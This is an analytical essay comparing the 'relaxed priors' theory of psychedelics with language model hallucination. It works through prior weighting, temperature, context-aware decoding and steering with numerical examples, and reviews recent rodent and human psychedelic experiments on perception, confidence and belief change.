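Barros tries to explain false answers, drawing on 35 articles about people and 40 about AI. The paper's account of gap-filling is close to the strong-priors account, because it attributes human hallucinations to expectations that override weak sensory input. If the same holds for language models, loosening their priors should reduce their errors.

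Barros's category of errors that come from context shows why it matters what counts as the prior. It includes an anxious person who hears footsteps in a creaking house and a chatbot that accepts a user's false premise and builds on it. The anxious person gives too much weight to an expectation, whereas the chatbot gives too much weight to the text in front of it and might have avoided the mistake by relying more on stored knowledge. Barros gives no formula connecting the prior in Bayes' theorem to a quantity in the network, so we can't tell from the paper which of the two errors is the right model for unsupported answers.

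### Stored knowledge against a document

The most natural counterpart of a prior is what the model would answer from stored knowledge alone. A document in the context is then the evidence, and an exponent $\lambda$ can set the weight of the prior:

$$P(y \mid \text{document}) \propto P(y)^{\lambda}\,L(y)$$

$P(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ without the document, and $L(y)$ measures how strongly the document supports it. With $\lambda = 1$ this is Bayes' theorem. In a choice among words, the exponent plays the same role as precision in a bell curve. Raising a bell curve to the power $\lambda$ multiplies its precision by $\lambda$, so an exponent of one quarter would reduce the listener's prior precision from 4 to 1.

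Suppose stored knowledge favours answer A over answer B by 9 to 1, and a document favours B by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 4, so A has a probability of 0.69. Halving the prior's exponent replaces the 9 with its square root, 3. The odds become 3 to 4, A falls to 0.43, and B becomes more likely. A temperature of 2 instead takes the square root of the combined odds, which gives 3 to 2, so A falls to 0.60 but remains more likely than B.

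| Change | Probability of A with the document | Probability of A without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Prior's exponent halved | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Evidence's exponent doubled | 0.36 | 0.90 |

Engineers can build a system in which the weight of the prior is a separate setting. *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding* (2026) describes one that works out words from neural recordings. One component scores candidate words from the recording, a language model scores them from the preceding words, and the researchers vary only the weight of the language model's score. The best weight was 0.5 when the language model was given the true preceding words and 0.15 when it was given the system's own guesses, some of which could be wrong. This fits the theory of precision, which implies that a prior based on less reliable information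 should get less weight.

An ordinary language model has no such setting, because it computes a single set of probabilities from its weights and the prompt together. The nearest thing is a method called context-aware decoding. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, ran each model both with and without a document. Dividing the first set of probabilities by the second shows how much the document changed the chances of each answer, and the method gives this ratio extra weight. In the notation above, the new probabilities are proportional to

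$$P(y)\,L(y)^{1+\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 1$, the document's 4 to 1 counts as 16 to 1, and A drops to 0.36. This sharpens the evidence instead of weakening the prior, so it leaves the model surer of B than a relaxed prior would. Adding a temperature of 2 brings the odds to 3 to 4, exactly as if the prior's exponent had halved. An engineer could therefore relax a model's prior, in this sense, by combining the two adjustments.

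The method made models follow documents more closely. Shi and colleagues describe a model called LLaMA that answered "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, although the document in its prompt listed three. They also tested models on documents in which a random name replaced the correct answer. The larger of their two LLaMA models gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method.

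However, the ratio is only a stand-in for evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, an irrelevant document would leave the odds unchanged, but *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that even an unrelated passage often displaces a stored answer. Choosing the strength of the adjustment is also a problem. *AdaCAD* (2024) sets it separately for each token, giving the document more weight the more it changes the model's probabilities. This works if the document is right, but a misleading document would gain weight in the same way, because disagreement alone does not show which source is wrong.

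*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) found that when a text prompt contradicts a stored fact, attention to the prompt in early layers suppresses the later components that would have supplied the fact. The context partly prevents the network from retrieving its prior, whereas in the listener's calculation a weakened prior stays in the weighted average and counts for less.

Researchers have also looked for attention heads, the units of the attention mechanism, that consistently favour either the context or stored knowledge. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), half of the heads that most strongly favoured the context in one kind of conflict favoured stored knowledge in another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) takes this to mean that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source. Researchers can estimate the weight of stored knowledge by comparing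 a model's outputs, but that weight may therefore not correspond to any one part of the network.

### Temperature

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that temperature raises the whole set of probabilities to a single power. Applied to the combined odds, this gives

$$\left[P(y)\,L(y)\right]^{1/T} = P(y)^{1/T}\,L(y)^{1/T}$$

so the prior and the evidence flatten together. For the listener in the dark room, a temperature of 2 would halve both precisions, from 4 to 2 and from 1 to 0.5. The belief would stay at 2 degrees and its precision would fall from 5 to 2.5. The listener would be less sure but no more open to what the ears report.

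Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature is the only linear rescaling of a model's scores that never changes the leading answer. A relaxed prior must be able to change that answer. In Carhart-Harris and Friston's account, the drug helps because it allows evidence to change beliefs that were previously too rigid.

Without any evidence, raising the temperature and relaxing the prior are the same operation, so the last column of the table shows 0.75 for both. This explains much of the appeal of Mahon's comparison. The flattened landscape in the relaxed-priors account represents only the prior, and someone deciding how to spend a free afternoon is mostly choosing among options already in mind. The two operations have different effects once new evidence arrives, and the relaxed-priors account is largely about what happens then.

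An operator also sets temperature as a single number that applies to every token. In predictive coding, different prediction errors can have different precisions, and Millidge and colleagues describe how evolution might have fixed some of these while learning adjusts others. Changing the temperature would therefore not be equivalent to taking a psychedelic that lowered precision only at the top of the hierarchy.

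Raising the temperature makes a single token choice more varied, but it can make a whole text less varied because software applies temperature separately at each token. Mattei and Loureiro give an example with two tokens, each with two possible values. The slightly more likely value of the first token leaves the second split almost evenly between its two values, while the less likely one makes the second nearly certain. A higher temperature makes that less likely first value more common, so the second token is nearly certain more often. With their numbers, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the whole text from about 1.55 bits to 1.52. The effect is tiny, and whether it matters in real models is an open question.

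The best support for the comparison comes from *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025), which found that creativity and false statements both increased with temperature. But the models in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) gave false answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely word, so a high temperature is not necessary for false answers.

Networks also contain entropy neurons, which act something like an internal temperature. They change how spread out the probabilities are but have less effect on their order. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned, such as a claim that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then held these neurons at their average activity. In the small model Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither source switched to the prompt's answer,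 against 0.3% when the researchers did the same to random neurons. Among answers that had come from stored knowledge, only 0.4% switched, against 0.2% with random neurons. The neurons seem to restrain copying from the prompt, but there is little sign here of stored knowledge being overridden.

When a language model becomes less certain, its probabilities move closer to how often each word occurs in ordinary text, according to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). The model falls back on this broader expectation about language rather than giving all words equal probability. A very high temperature would flatten that expectation too, making all words almost equally likely.

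### The sharpness of attention

Attention has its own temperature, the number that divides the match between query and key before the softmax. A larger number spreads attention across more tokens instead of concentrating it on a few. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an interpretation of this number as a precision for the whole network. This is reasonable, because attention weights determine how much each token counts, much as precision does for signals in predictive coding.

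Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, worked out what the best divisor would be in a simplified network that learns a numerical rule from examples in its prompt. In one special case it is approximately

$$\tau_{\text{best}} \approx a + \frac{1}{l}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{b} + a\,d\right)$$

Here $l$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their noise, $b$ is the variance of the rules the network might be given, $a$ is the variance of the inputs, and $d$ is the number of inputs. Noisier examples require more diffuse attention, but the noise matters less as the prompt grows. Demir and Doğan saw the same tendency in Llama2-7B, a full language model, when they gave wrong answers to some of the example questions in its prompt.

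The best divisor depends mainly on how reliable the evidence is. The prior enters only through $\sigma^2/b$, the precision of the prior divided by the precision of an example. Sharper attention would be best if either the prior were weaker or the examples were cleaner so, as with the listener's belief, someone who saw only the sharpening could not tell which had changed. The formula describes what an engineer should choose and does not imply that a model adjusts the divisor for itself.

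Attention weights also differ from precisions in that they must sum to one, so they can't all rise together. Suppose five equally reliable witnesses all become more reliable. Their precisions rise, and a listener who combines their reports becomes surer, but attention weights would still give each witness a fifth. *Attention* (2023) notes that a softmax can regulate prediction errors much as precision does, but that it also tends to let one signal dominate. *APE* (2025), which presents a method for handling long prompts, reports that sharpening attention also changed how much the context received as a whole, and adds a second scaling factor to compensate.

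### Instructions and personas

People sometimes "drug" a chatbot by telling it that it has taken LSD. *LLMs on Drugs* (2025) tests such prompts, changing only the persona text and keeping the model and its sampling settings fixed. The prompt gives the model additional evidence about what kind of text should come next. This may well change its answers, but a model that has learned from stories about drug trips can imitate one without any loosening of its stored knowledge.

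Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give this idea a mathematical form. They showed models up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona and measured how likely the next answer was to fit it. They also used *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity. Their formula for the log odds that the model adopts the persona is

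$$\log \text{odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ stands for the prior, $m$ is the strength of the steering, $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each case. The examples count as evidence, with each new one adding a little less than the one before. Steering moves the prior. On data held back from the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the models' behaviour.

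Steering comes closer than any prompt to acting on a prior directly, but it pushes the odds of every belief in one direction, whereas relaxing a prior moves them towards even. Suppose steering divides the odds of a belief by 3. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, as they would if the exponent were halved. But odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 27, while halving the exponent would bring them to 1 to 3. For the listener, steering would be like expecting the voice from the left instead of being less sure where to expect it.

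Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to average behaviour in choices between adopting a persona and not adopting it, and steering had no clear effect on some models. An instruction such as "answer only from the document" might change the weight of stored knowledge more directly. It would work because the model has learned to follow such instructions, and its effect could differ between questions.

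### An exact date from a flat distribution

Sometimes a model has no strong prior to relax, as with the minor poet's birth month. Suppose somebody asks for a stranger's exact birthday, the network gives all 365 dates about the same probability, and sampling picks 14 March. Relaxing the prior would change nothing, because equal probabilities stay equal when raised to the same power. Halving the exponent therefore leaves a flat distribution flat, and so does sampling at any temperature.

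At a temperature of zero, the answer becomes more misleading, because the software prints 14 March every time even if that date is only slightly more probable than any other. A user who repeats the question gets the same date again, which looks like certainty.

To make this mistake, the model must strongly expect a date to come next. If it gave most of its probability to "I don't know", it would rarely print a date. Its expectation is therefore strong about the form of the answer and weak about the content, so neither "strong priors" nor "weak priors" describes the whole error. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains false statements as plausible strings to which the model gives a high probability. That is right about the form of the sentence but not about the date itself, since 14 March has a probability below 0.3%.

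Asking a model the same question many times would show the spread of its answers. Sampling at a temperature of 1, with no words excluded, avoids distorting how often each answer appears, but *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) finds no clear reason to treat these frequencies as degrees of belief.

### Four predictions

If language models give unsupported answers because their priors are too weak, then weakening the stored knowledge of a model that does know something should have four effects:

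1. The model should give more unsupported answers.
2. Its confidence should fall.
3. Its answers should vary more from one sample to the next.
4. The context should sway it more.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of the sizes if A is the correct answer and B has no reliable support. The first three rows are for a question asked without a document.

| Quantity | Before | Prior's exponent halved | Temperature of 2 |
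|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the unsupported answer B | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Probability of the leading answer | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance that two samples disagree | 18% | 38% | 38% |
| Fall in A's probability when the document arrives | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

A weaker prior should produce more unsupported answers only when the context lacks the right answer. When the context contains it, a weaker prior should help. Shi and colleagues found that context-aware decoding, which weakens the prior, made summaries more faithful to their source articles in all eight models they tested. A fair test therefore has to weaken stored knowledge and use questions that the model can answer only from that knowledge. If Barros is right that strong priors cause the errors, false answers should become rarer even on these questions.

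The prediction about confidence has an exception. When beliefs are bell curves, weakening the prior always leaves a less certain belief. With a choice between two answers, it can increase certainty if strong evidence contradicts the prior. Suppose the document favoured B by 99 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. B would have a probability of 0.92 under the full prior, and halving the prior's exponent would raise it to 0.97. Without strong contrary evidence, a relaxed prior should make the model less sure, and the model should also hedge more if its wording reflects its probabilities.

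More varied answers would be weak evidence for a relaxed prior, because a higher temperature should usually produce them too. The effect of context distinguishes the two better, because relaxing the prior increases the document's influence on the answers, while raising the temperature weakens every influence on them, including the document's. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that when a model's temperature was raised from 0.3 to 0.7, its responses varied more but did not depend more on particular features of the prompt.

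## Experiments with psychedelics in people and animals

If psychedelics weaken priors, people who take them should rely less on expectations and more on their senses. Two studies from 2026 tested this in rodents, and their results seem to conflict. Mice on psilocybin relied more on what they saw, while rats on psilocybin more often heard a sound that nobody had played.

### Mice watching lights, rats listening for a tone

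Delgado-Sallent, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Psychedelics shift decision strategies and reconfigure orbitofrontal dynamics*, trained 84 mice to choose between a left and a right port. Every tenth of a second, a light flashed at one of them. The correct port, which changed at random from trial to trial, had an 80% chance of getting each flash. A mouse could watch for up to eight seconds before poking its nose into a port, and a correct choice earned it a drop of sugar water.

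The mice did not always use the flashes. A statistical model sorted their behaviour into three states. In the "sensory-engaged" state, their choices followed the flashes closely. In the other two, they favoured the left port or the right port, influenced by habits such as returning to a port that had just given a reward. A mouse tended to stay in one state for many trials, and it was slower and more accurate when engaged.

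Psilocybin made the 42 mice that received it slower and more accurate, and both effects grew with the dose. The mice also spent more time in the engaged state. The researchers fitted a drift diffusion model to find out how the decisions had changed. In this model, evidence for each side adds up until it reaches a threshold and the animal chooses. Psilocybin clearly raised the threshold but had only a modest effect on how fast the evidence built up, so the mice seem to have waited for more flashes rather than seen them better. Cocaine and the sedative diazepam had no such effect, so general stimulation or drowsiness is unlikely to explain the change.

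A higher threshold can make a habit look weaker without weakening it. Suppose a habit gives the left port a head start worth one flash, and a mouse chooses as soon as one side is two flashes ahead. The mouse then needs one extra flash on the left to go left, but three extra flashes on the right to go right. With these lights, it would pick left on 62% of trials and be correct on 87%. If it waited for a lead of three flashes, with the same head start, it would pick left on 53% of trials and be correct on 97%. Psilocybin raised the threshold in the biased states as well as in the engaged one, so the mice may have shifted away from habit partly because they waited for more evidence.

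The relaxed-priors account would predict a smaller head start, and it does not obviously explain a higher threshold. At moderate doses, ketamine improved accuracy and raised the threshold much as psilocybin did, although it acts mainly on a different receptor. The effects in these mice may therefore not depend on the serotonin 2A receptor. This is a further difficulty for the relaxed-priors account, which starts from that receptor.

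*Psilocybin increases hallucination-like perception via over-reliance on perceptual priors* (Lonergan et al., 2026), a conference abstract from Humboldt University in Berlin, describes an experiment in which rats listened to noise and reported whether it contained a sound of rising pitch. Rewards for correct answers came after a random delay, so the researchers could measure a rat's confidence by how long it was willing to wait. When a rat confidently reported a sound that had not played, they counted it as a hallucination-like percept.

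Psilocybin and LSD both made these confident false alarms more common. Ketanserin, a drug that blocks the serotonin 2A receptor, abolished psilocybin's effect. In a Bayesian model of the rats' choices, the increase came from heavier reliance on priors relative to the sound. Overall performance barely changed, so the rats presumably made up for the false alarms by detecting more of the real sounds, as they would if they expected a sound more strongly.

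*Neural signatures of psilocybin-evoked hallucination-like perception* (Kassybayeva, 2026), a companion abstract, gives a reason to doubt that the rats had just got into the habit of answering "present". A rat answering from habit should have made more low-confidence errors and given up waiting sooner, but low-confidence errors did not increase. In recordings from more than a thousand neurons, the activity of some neurons that encoded the prior also predicted the false alarms. Neither abstract gives the number of rats or the size of the increase, and the two studies do not independently confirm each other because they come from one university and use the same task and dose.

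Waiting time could also mislead as a measure of confidence in an animal on a psychedelic. According to PsyPost's *Psilocybin alters time perception by disrupting working memory and attention* (2026), psilocybin disrupts people's timing of intervals from seconds to minutes. A rat that had lost track of time could wait longer without being more confident. However, Lonergan reports that confidence was largely unchanged overall, so a general distortion of time probably doesn't explain the extra false alarms.

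### Is a habit the same kind of prior as an expectation?

A habit and an expectation look alike in a formula, where odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "left" have the same effect on a decision as odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "there is a sound". Delgado-Sallent and colleagues use this similarity to suggest that the relaxed-priors account could be widened to cover both, although they acknowledge that the mice's biases were not expectations about what they would see.

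But a habit can change what an animal does without changing what it perceives, just as someone who always takes the left-hand escalator does not see it as closer. The correct port was random, so the mice's habits did not help them, and ignoring those habits could only bring more sugar water. A mouse that became more careful for any reason would therefore have ignored them too. The rats' expectation affected what they reported hearing and how long they would wait based on that report, which is much closer to the meaning of "prior" in theories of hallucination.

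Both results can therefore be right, since psilocybin may loosen habits of choice while strengthening expectations about sounds. The mixed account, in which psychedelics strengthen some beliefs and relax others, fits this best because it predicts stronger perceptual expectations at moderate doses. It doesn't clearly predict the effect on a preference for the left-hand port. Neither experiment tests Carhart-Harris and Friston's main claim, which is about general assumptions such as what kind of person one is.

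A better test would measure both in the same animals at the same dose, and vary what the animals expect. Giving a prior more weight produces false alarms only if the prior favours a sound. Suppose the odds of a sound are 3 to 1 before a trial, and the noise is six times as probable without a sound as with one. The probability of a sound is then 33%. Doubling the prior's exponent turns the 3 into a 9 and raises the probability to 60%. If the rats had learned that sounds were rare, doubling the exponent would lower the probability instead, and they should make fewer false alarms on psilocybin. A drug that made them say "present" more readily for some other reason would still produce more false alarms.

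### Illusions and timing in people

The experiments that tested people while they were on a psychedelic are small. Several use an illusion called surround suppression, in which a patch of stripes looks fainter when bolder stripes surround it. For a doctoral dissertation, *Psychedelic Vision*, Swanson (2022) tested six people who took 25 mg of psilocybin in one session and a placebo in another. They compared a surrounded patch, whose real contrast was 50%, with one that had nothing around it. The table gives the apparent contrast of the surrounded patch.

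| What surrounded the patch | Placebo | Psilocybin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.7% | 48.1% |
| Stripes at right angles to its own | 45.8% | 40.5% |
| Stripes parallel to its own | 40.9% | 33.4% |

Psilocybin hardly changed how people saw the patch on its own but strengthened the illusion, which suggests that the surroundings had more influence on what they saw. The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the overall effect of the drug only just reached significance and the test of whether that effect depended on the surround did not. Swanson also found that the illusion was stronger when people reported more intense visual effects. But each person had one placebo session and one psilocybin session, so this mostly shows that both changed when people took the drug.

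Low doses of LSD had no such effect in *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception* (Jaeckel, Logvinski and colleagues, 2026). The analysis of the illusion covered 24 people who took a placebo, 10 micrograms and 20 micrograms in separate sessions. The results were about 200 times more probable if the drug had no effect on the illusion than if it had one. Yet on 20 micrograms the same people reported that the world looked blurrier, more saturated and more in motion. The blur contrasts with the reports of unusually sharp vision under psychedelics that supporters of strengthened priors cite.

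The difference in dose probably explains much of the disagreement. Jaeckel and colleagues estimate that 20 micrograms of LSD corresponds to about 4 mg of psilocybin. They cite an experiment in which 5 and 10 mg of psilocybin strengthened another illusion, where a circle's apparent size depends on the circles around it. They also ran their own task four hours after the dose, when the drug's effects were past their peak and participants had already done about two hours of other tests.

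Safron and colleagues predicted that low doses would make people more susceptible to illusions and high doses would make them less susceptible. Swanson's participants became more susceptible after a high dose, contrary to the prediction for high doses. But surround suppression is a poor measure of a prior. Neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex inhibit one another, which probably produces part of the illusion without any expectation from higher brain areas, so a drug could strengthen this inhibition without changing any beliefs.

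Timing tasks could provide a cleaner test of whether psychedelics weaken priors. People reproducing a mixture of intervals usually make the short ones too long and the long ones too short, because they lean towards the average. If the average is 2 seconds and gets a fifth of the weight, they will reproduce 1 second as 1.2 and 3 seconds as 2.8. Halving the weight of this prior would move the answers apart, to 1.1 and 2.9, whereas a drug that changed the speed of a person's inner clock would shift both in the same direction.

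*The effects of microdose LSD on time perception* (Yanakieva, Polychroni and colleagues, 2018) reports a placebo-controlled trial of tiny doses of LSD. Low doses change how people reproduce time intervals, and Jaeckel and colleagues mention that this may involve dopamine. But the change would be evidence about priors only if it affected how strongly people's responses are pulled towards the average interval. Even that would be ambiguous if psilocybin's timing errors come from poor working memory, as PsyPost reports. Someone who remembers an interval less precisely should rely more on the average, even though their prior is no stronger.

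### Confidence in beliefs about oneself

One study asked people directly how confident they were. Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025), in *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, had 11 healthy volunteers write down positive and negative beliefs about themselves and about another person. The volunteers took 1 mg of psilocybin, which is close to a placebo, and 25 mg four weeks later. They rated their confidence before each dose, four hours after it and four weeks after it. These are the average ratings for the higher dose:

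| Belief | Before | Four hours after | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, about oneself | 72 | 57 | 50 |
| Positive, about oneself | 84 | 76 | 89 |
| Negative, about another person | 78 | 69 | 79 |
| Positive, about another person | 97 | 97 | 93 |

At four hours, three of the four ratings had fallen, in the direction the relaxed-priors account predicts, but none of the falls was statistically significant. For negative beliefs about oneself, the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 35. The only significant fall during a session came after the 1 mg dose, when confidence in negative beliefs about another person dropped from 85 to 75. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing falls of a similar size to the 25 mg dose.

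The fall in confidence in negative self-beliefs was significant four weeks later, and by then confidence in positive self-beliefs was higher than at the start. Zeifman and colleagues describe this as beliefs being revised after they are relaxed. They also found that people whose confidence in negative self-beliefs fell more had larger gains in well-being. The result is encouraging, but the study had only 11 participants, everyone took the small dose first, and the setting was supportive. People who feel better for any reason will probably also be less confident in negative beliefs about themselves.

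Confidence rose in some beliefs and fell in others. This matters for the relaxed-priors account because a drug that only lowered the precision of beliefs about oneself should not leave people surer of the flattering ones. The later ratings look more like a change in what people believed than a lasting drop in how firmly they believed it.

### Days and weeks after a dose

The best evidence for weakened sensory predictions comes from people and mice tested after the drug had left their bodies. In *Psychedelics relax predictive processing in the post-acute period*, West, Imai and colleagues (2026) tested 16 people who had taken psilocybin or, in one case, LSD during the previous three weeks, and 16 who had not taken a psychedelic recently. Participants had to look at a star that appeared on a screen, usually in the same place.

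People can move their eyes exceptionally fast when they know where something will appear. The comparison group made these fast movements on 10.5% of trials when the star appeared in the expected place and on 4.1% when it did not. Recent users made them on 4.3% and 3.0% of trials, respectively. Scalp electrodes recorded a similar difference between the groups. The comparison group's early brain response was weaker when the star appeared in the expected place, but recent users' response was about the same in both cases. The fast movements were more common in people who had taken the drug longer ago, which suggests that the effect fades. A second group, who had taken the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, showed much the same pattern.

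One result does not fit the relaxed-priors account so well. Sometimes the star moved to a new place and stayed there, and its colour signalled whether the move was lasting. Recent users adjusted to these lasting moves just as the comparison group did. Under the relaxed-priors account, prediction errors should change beliefs more easily, but recent users relied less on their predictions without any sign of revising them faster.

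Recent users had chosen to take the drug, and more of them used cannabis often, though excluding the frequent cannabis users did not change the pattern. West and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on mice, injecting 12 with psilocybin and 7 with salt water. The mice repeatedly saw four identical striped patterns followed by a different one, so the change became predictable. A day after the injection, the visual cortex of the salt-water mice damped its response to the expected change, while that of the psilocybin mice responded strongly, as it would to a surprise. Occasionally a fifth identical pattern appeared instead. The visual cortex of the salt-water mice responded when the change was missing, but that of the psilocybin mice showed no clear response.

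The researchers also measured how well activity in the anterior cingulate area, a frontal region, predicted later activity in the visual cortex. This influence had weakened relative to that of the visual cortex on the frontal region. Yet the frontal neurons that connect to the visual cortex had grown more or larger spines, the small outgrowths that receive signals from other cells. West and colleagues suggest that the growth was too indiscriminate to be useful, because new connections blurred the patterns that had carried specific predictions. They have not yet tested this by blocking the growth.

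These results don't show what happens during a trip. West and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which the brain's response to surprising stimuli was smaller while people were on a psychedelic. A day or more later, the response to predictable stimuli is too large. Both effects shrink the difference between the brain's responses to expected and unexpected events, but only the later one looks like the loss of a prediction.

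Other later effects suggest stronger expectations. Greenwald, Waade and colleagues (2026), in *Persisting perceptual abnormalities in psychedelic users are associated with conditioned hallucinations*, surveyed 186 people who had used psychedelics and gave them a visual version of the conditioning task that Powers and colleagues used with voice-hearers. People with lasting visual disturbances reported seeing things that were not there more often and with more confidence. They could detect fainter images than the others but were worse at telling whether an image was present. They also tended to have started using psychedelics younger and taken higher doses.

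The strong-priors account would explain this by a greater weight on expectations, but the evidence for that was unclear. Greenwald and colleagues think priors and sensory evidence may both have become more precise. In the example of the listener in the dark room, doubling both precisions leaves the belief at 2 degrees but raises the belief's precision from 5 to 10. The listener becomes much more certain without relying more on the prior, so confident errors do not require a shift in the balance between prior and sensory evidence.

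The disturbances were most closely associated with lower "decision precision". When decision precision falls, answers become more random, much as a language model's do at a higher temperature. Greenwald and colleagues suggest that people with the disturbances have noisy vision that is quick to detect things, and that expectations turn the noise into something recognisable. Because the survey was based on past drug use, we cannot tell from it whether the drugs caused the disturbances or whether people already prone to them noticed them more afterwards.

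### When people become surer

*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* initially surveyed 866 people who planned to attend a psychedelic ceremony, and compared beliefs over time in 122 of them. They had moved modestly away from materialism four weeks after the ceremony and slightly further after six months. The shift was larger in people who had never taken a psychedelic before.

The growing confidence in panpsychism came from people who had held moderate views on it, but 37% of those who had firmly held that mind and matter are separate moved to having no clear preference. The questionnaire recorded how strongly people agreed with each statement, which is not quite the same as how sure they were, since a person can be certain of a moderate position.

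A clinical trial of depression treatments gives some reason to think the drug itself contributed. Beliefs shifted away from materialism in the 30 patients who received psilocybin but not in the 29 who received escitalopram, an ordinary antidepressant. However, the difference between the groups barely passed a lenient statistical test, and patients on a strong dose of psilocybin can usually guess which drug they took. The survey also supports the suspicion that the people present influence the change, because those who felt emotionally in step with others at the ceremony changed their beliefs more, especially if they tended to conform.

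Jaeckel and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings for insightfulness on 20 micrograms of LSD, a dose too small to affect the illusion. Whether the drugs make *false* insights more convincing is a separate question. Researchers could test this by giving Laukkonen and colleagues' anagrams to people on psilocybin or a placebo and seeing whether an "aha" moment makes an unrelated statement seem truer to the psilocybin group than to the placebo group.

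Psychologists distinguish recollection, which brings back details such as where and when something happened, from familiarity, which is only a feeling of having encountered something before. When people take psilocybin before studying a list, they later recollect less of it, but familiarity tends to increase, according to the review of earlier work in *Ayahuasca enhances the formation of hippocampal-dependent episodic memory*. This combination could make someone feel sure they had seen something that only resembles what they saw. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* (2025) also raises the possibility that false memories could form this way.

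The direct evidence is mixed so far. In the ayahuasca study, experienced users formed better memories of events after taking the drink and were no more susceptible to false memories. They were not a random sample, and years of experience may have taught them to handle the drink's effects.

Outside the laboratory, people have reported remembering their own births and past lives after taking LSD. Some patients believe they have recovered memories of abuse. *Questioning the recovery of dissociated traumatic memories under psilocybin* (2025) responds to a report of such cases in people treated for anorexia nervosa, and argues that the report does not establish that the memories were accurate or that the patients had ever lost them. Carhart-Harris and Friston had a patient who reported a recovered memory, and they suggest treating such experiences as "psychologically real", meaning that the experiences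 close a gap in a person's understanding. This may be sensible in therapy, but false memories can close such a gap just as well as true ones.

### What brain recordings add

In the largest imaging study so far, Girn, Bzdok and colleagues pooled 11 sets of brain scans from 267 people who had taken psilocybin, LSD, mescaline, DMT or ayahuasca. According to Nature Asia's *Your brain on psychedelics* (2026), the clearest common effect was a stronger connection between networks involved in higher-level thinking and those involved in sight and touch. Earlier, smaller studies had reported that psychedelics weaken the connections within individual networks, but the pooled data showed this only in some cases.

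Bzdok says in The Neuro's *How psychedelic drugs change the brain* that the drugs "appear to relax the brain's usual top-down control". The finding is compatible with both that and the reverse, because "connection" here means that activity in two places rises and falls together. Connection would increase whether the senses had more influence on higher regions or higher regions had more influence on the senses.

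Testing the relaxed-priors account requires knowing which way signals travel in the brain. In a study published in PNAS in 2026, a Stanford University team tracked the movement of brain activity with a method engineers use to follow motion between video frames. The study covered psilocybin, LSD and MDMA, and included nine comparisons between a drug and a control condition in people and mice, according to Healing Maps' *Why Some Psychedelic Sessions Turn Frightening*. Petrova's *Psychedelics reduce bottom-up brain activity in the default mode network* (2026) reports that the drugs reduced the flow of activity from sensory regions up into the default-mode network. The relaxed-priors account predicts that this flow would increase.

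The result held in both people and mice, although the recording methods were very different. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended a core assumption about how psychedelics alter brain function* reports that the researchers used brain scans that track changes in blood flow in people, and fluorescent markers that show the activity of neurons more directly in mice. The result is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one method. Still, MDMA is not a classic psychedelic, and a measure confined to the default-mode network could miss effects elsewhere in the brain.

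An earlier study of DMT reached the opposite conclusion. People on the drug with their eyes closed had weaker alpha waves travelling down from higher brain regions and stronger waves travelling up, which the researchers took as support for relaxed priors. *Stroboscopic light stimulation as a controllable probe of the psilocybin state* relies on this result and adds the caution that precision can change without any change in the size of a signal. In several experiments, psychedelics have reduced the brain's response to a stimulus.

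The direction of a wave is also an uncertain guide to the strength of a prior. *A hierarchical multiscale model of forward and backward alpha-band traveling waves* describes a simulated visual system in which waves could travel up or down. Adding a second upward route through the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, made upward waves more common when there was nothing to see, even though no prior had been changed.

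Psilocybin may strengthen the influence of higher visual regions when people see things with their eyes closed. In *Neural mechanisms of psychedelic visual imagery*, researchers scanned 24 people after psilocybin and after a placebo, and fitted a model of how four brain regions affected one another. On psilocybin, visual regions responded less to their input, and higher visual regions inhibited earlier ones less. The researchers interpret the reduced inhibition as stronger top-down influence during imagery.

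Experiments on mice fit part of this account. Drugs that activate the serotonin 2A receptor can weaken the visual cortex's response to what the eyes see. That could let remembered or expected images fill in for the missing input, even if no expectation has become stronger. In the dark-room example, halving the precision of the listener's hearing from 1 to 0.5 leaves the belief 1.1 degrees from the expected position instead of 2. The listener relies more on the prior because the evidence is less precise. The same could be true of the rats in the Berlin study, since its model measured the weight of the prior relative to the sound. But weaker hearing should also have made the rats worse at the task, and their overall performance did not decline.

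This account is a problem for the relaxed-priors theory because it attributes hallucinations to a relatively strong prior and needs no change at the top of the hierarchy. However, it does not explain why the mice that watched the flashes still used visual evidence while on the drug.

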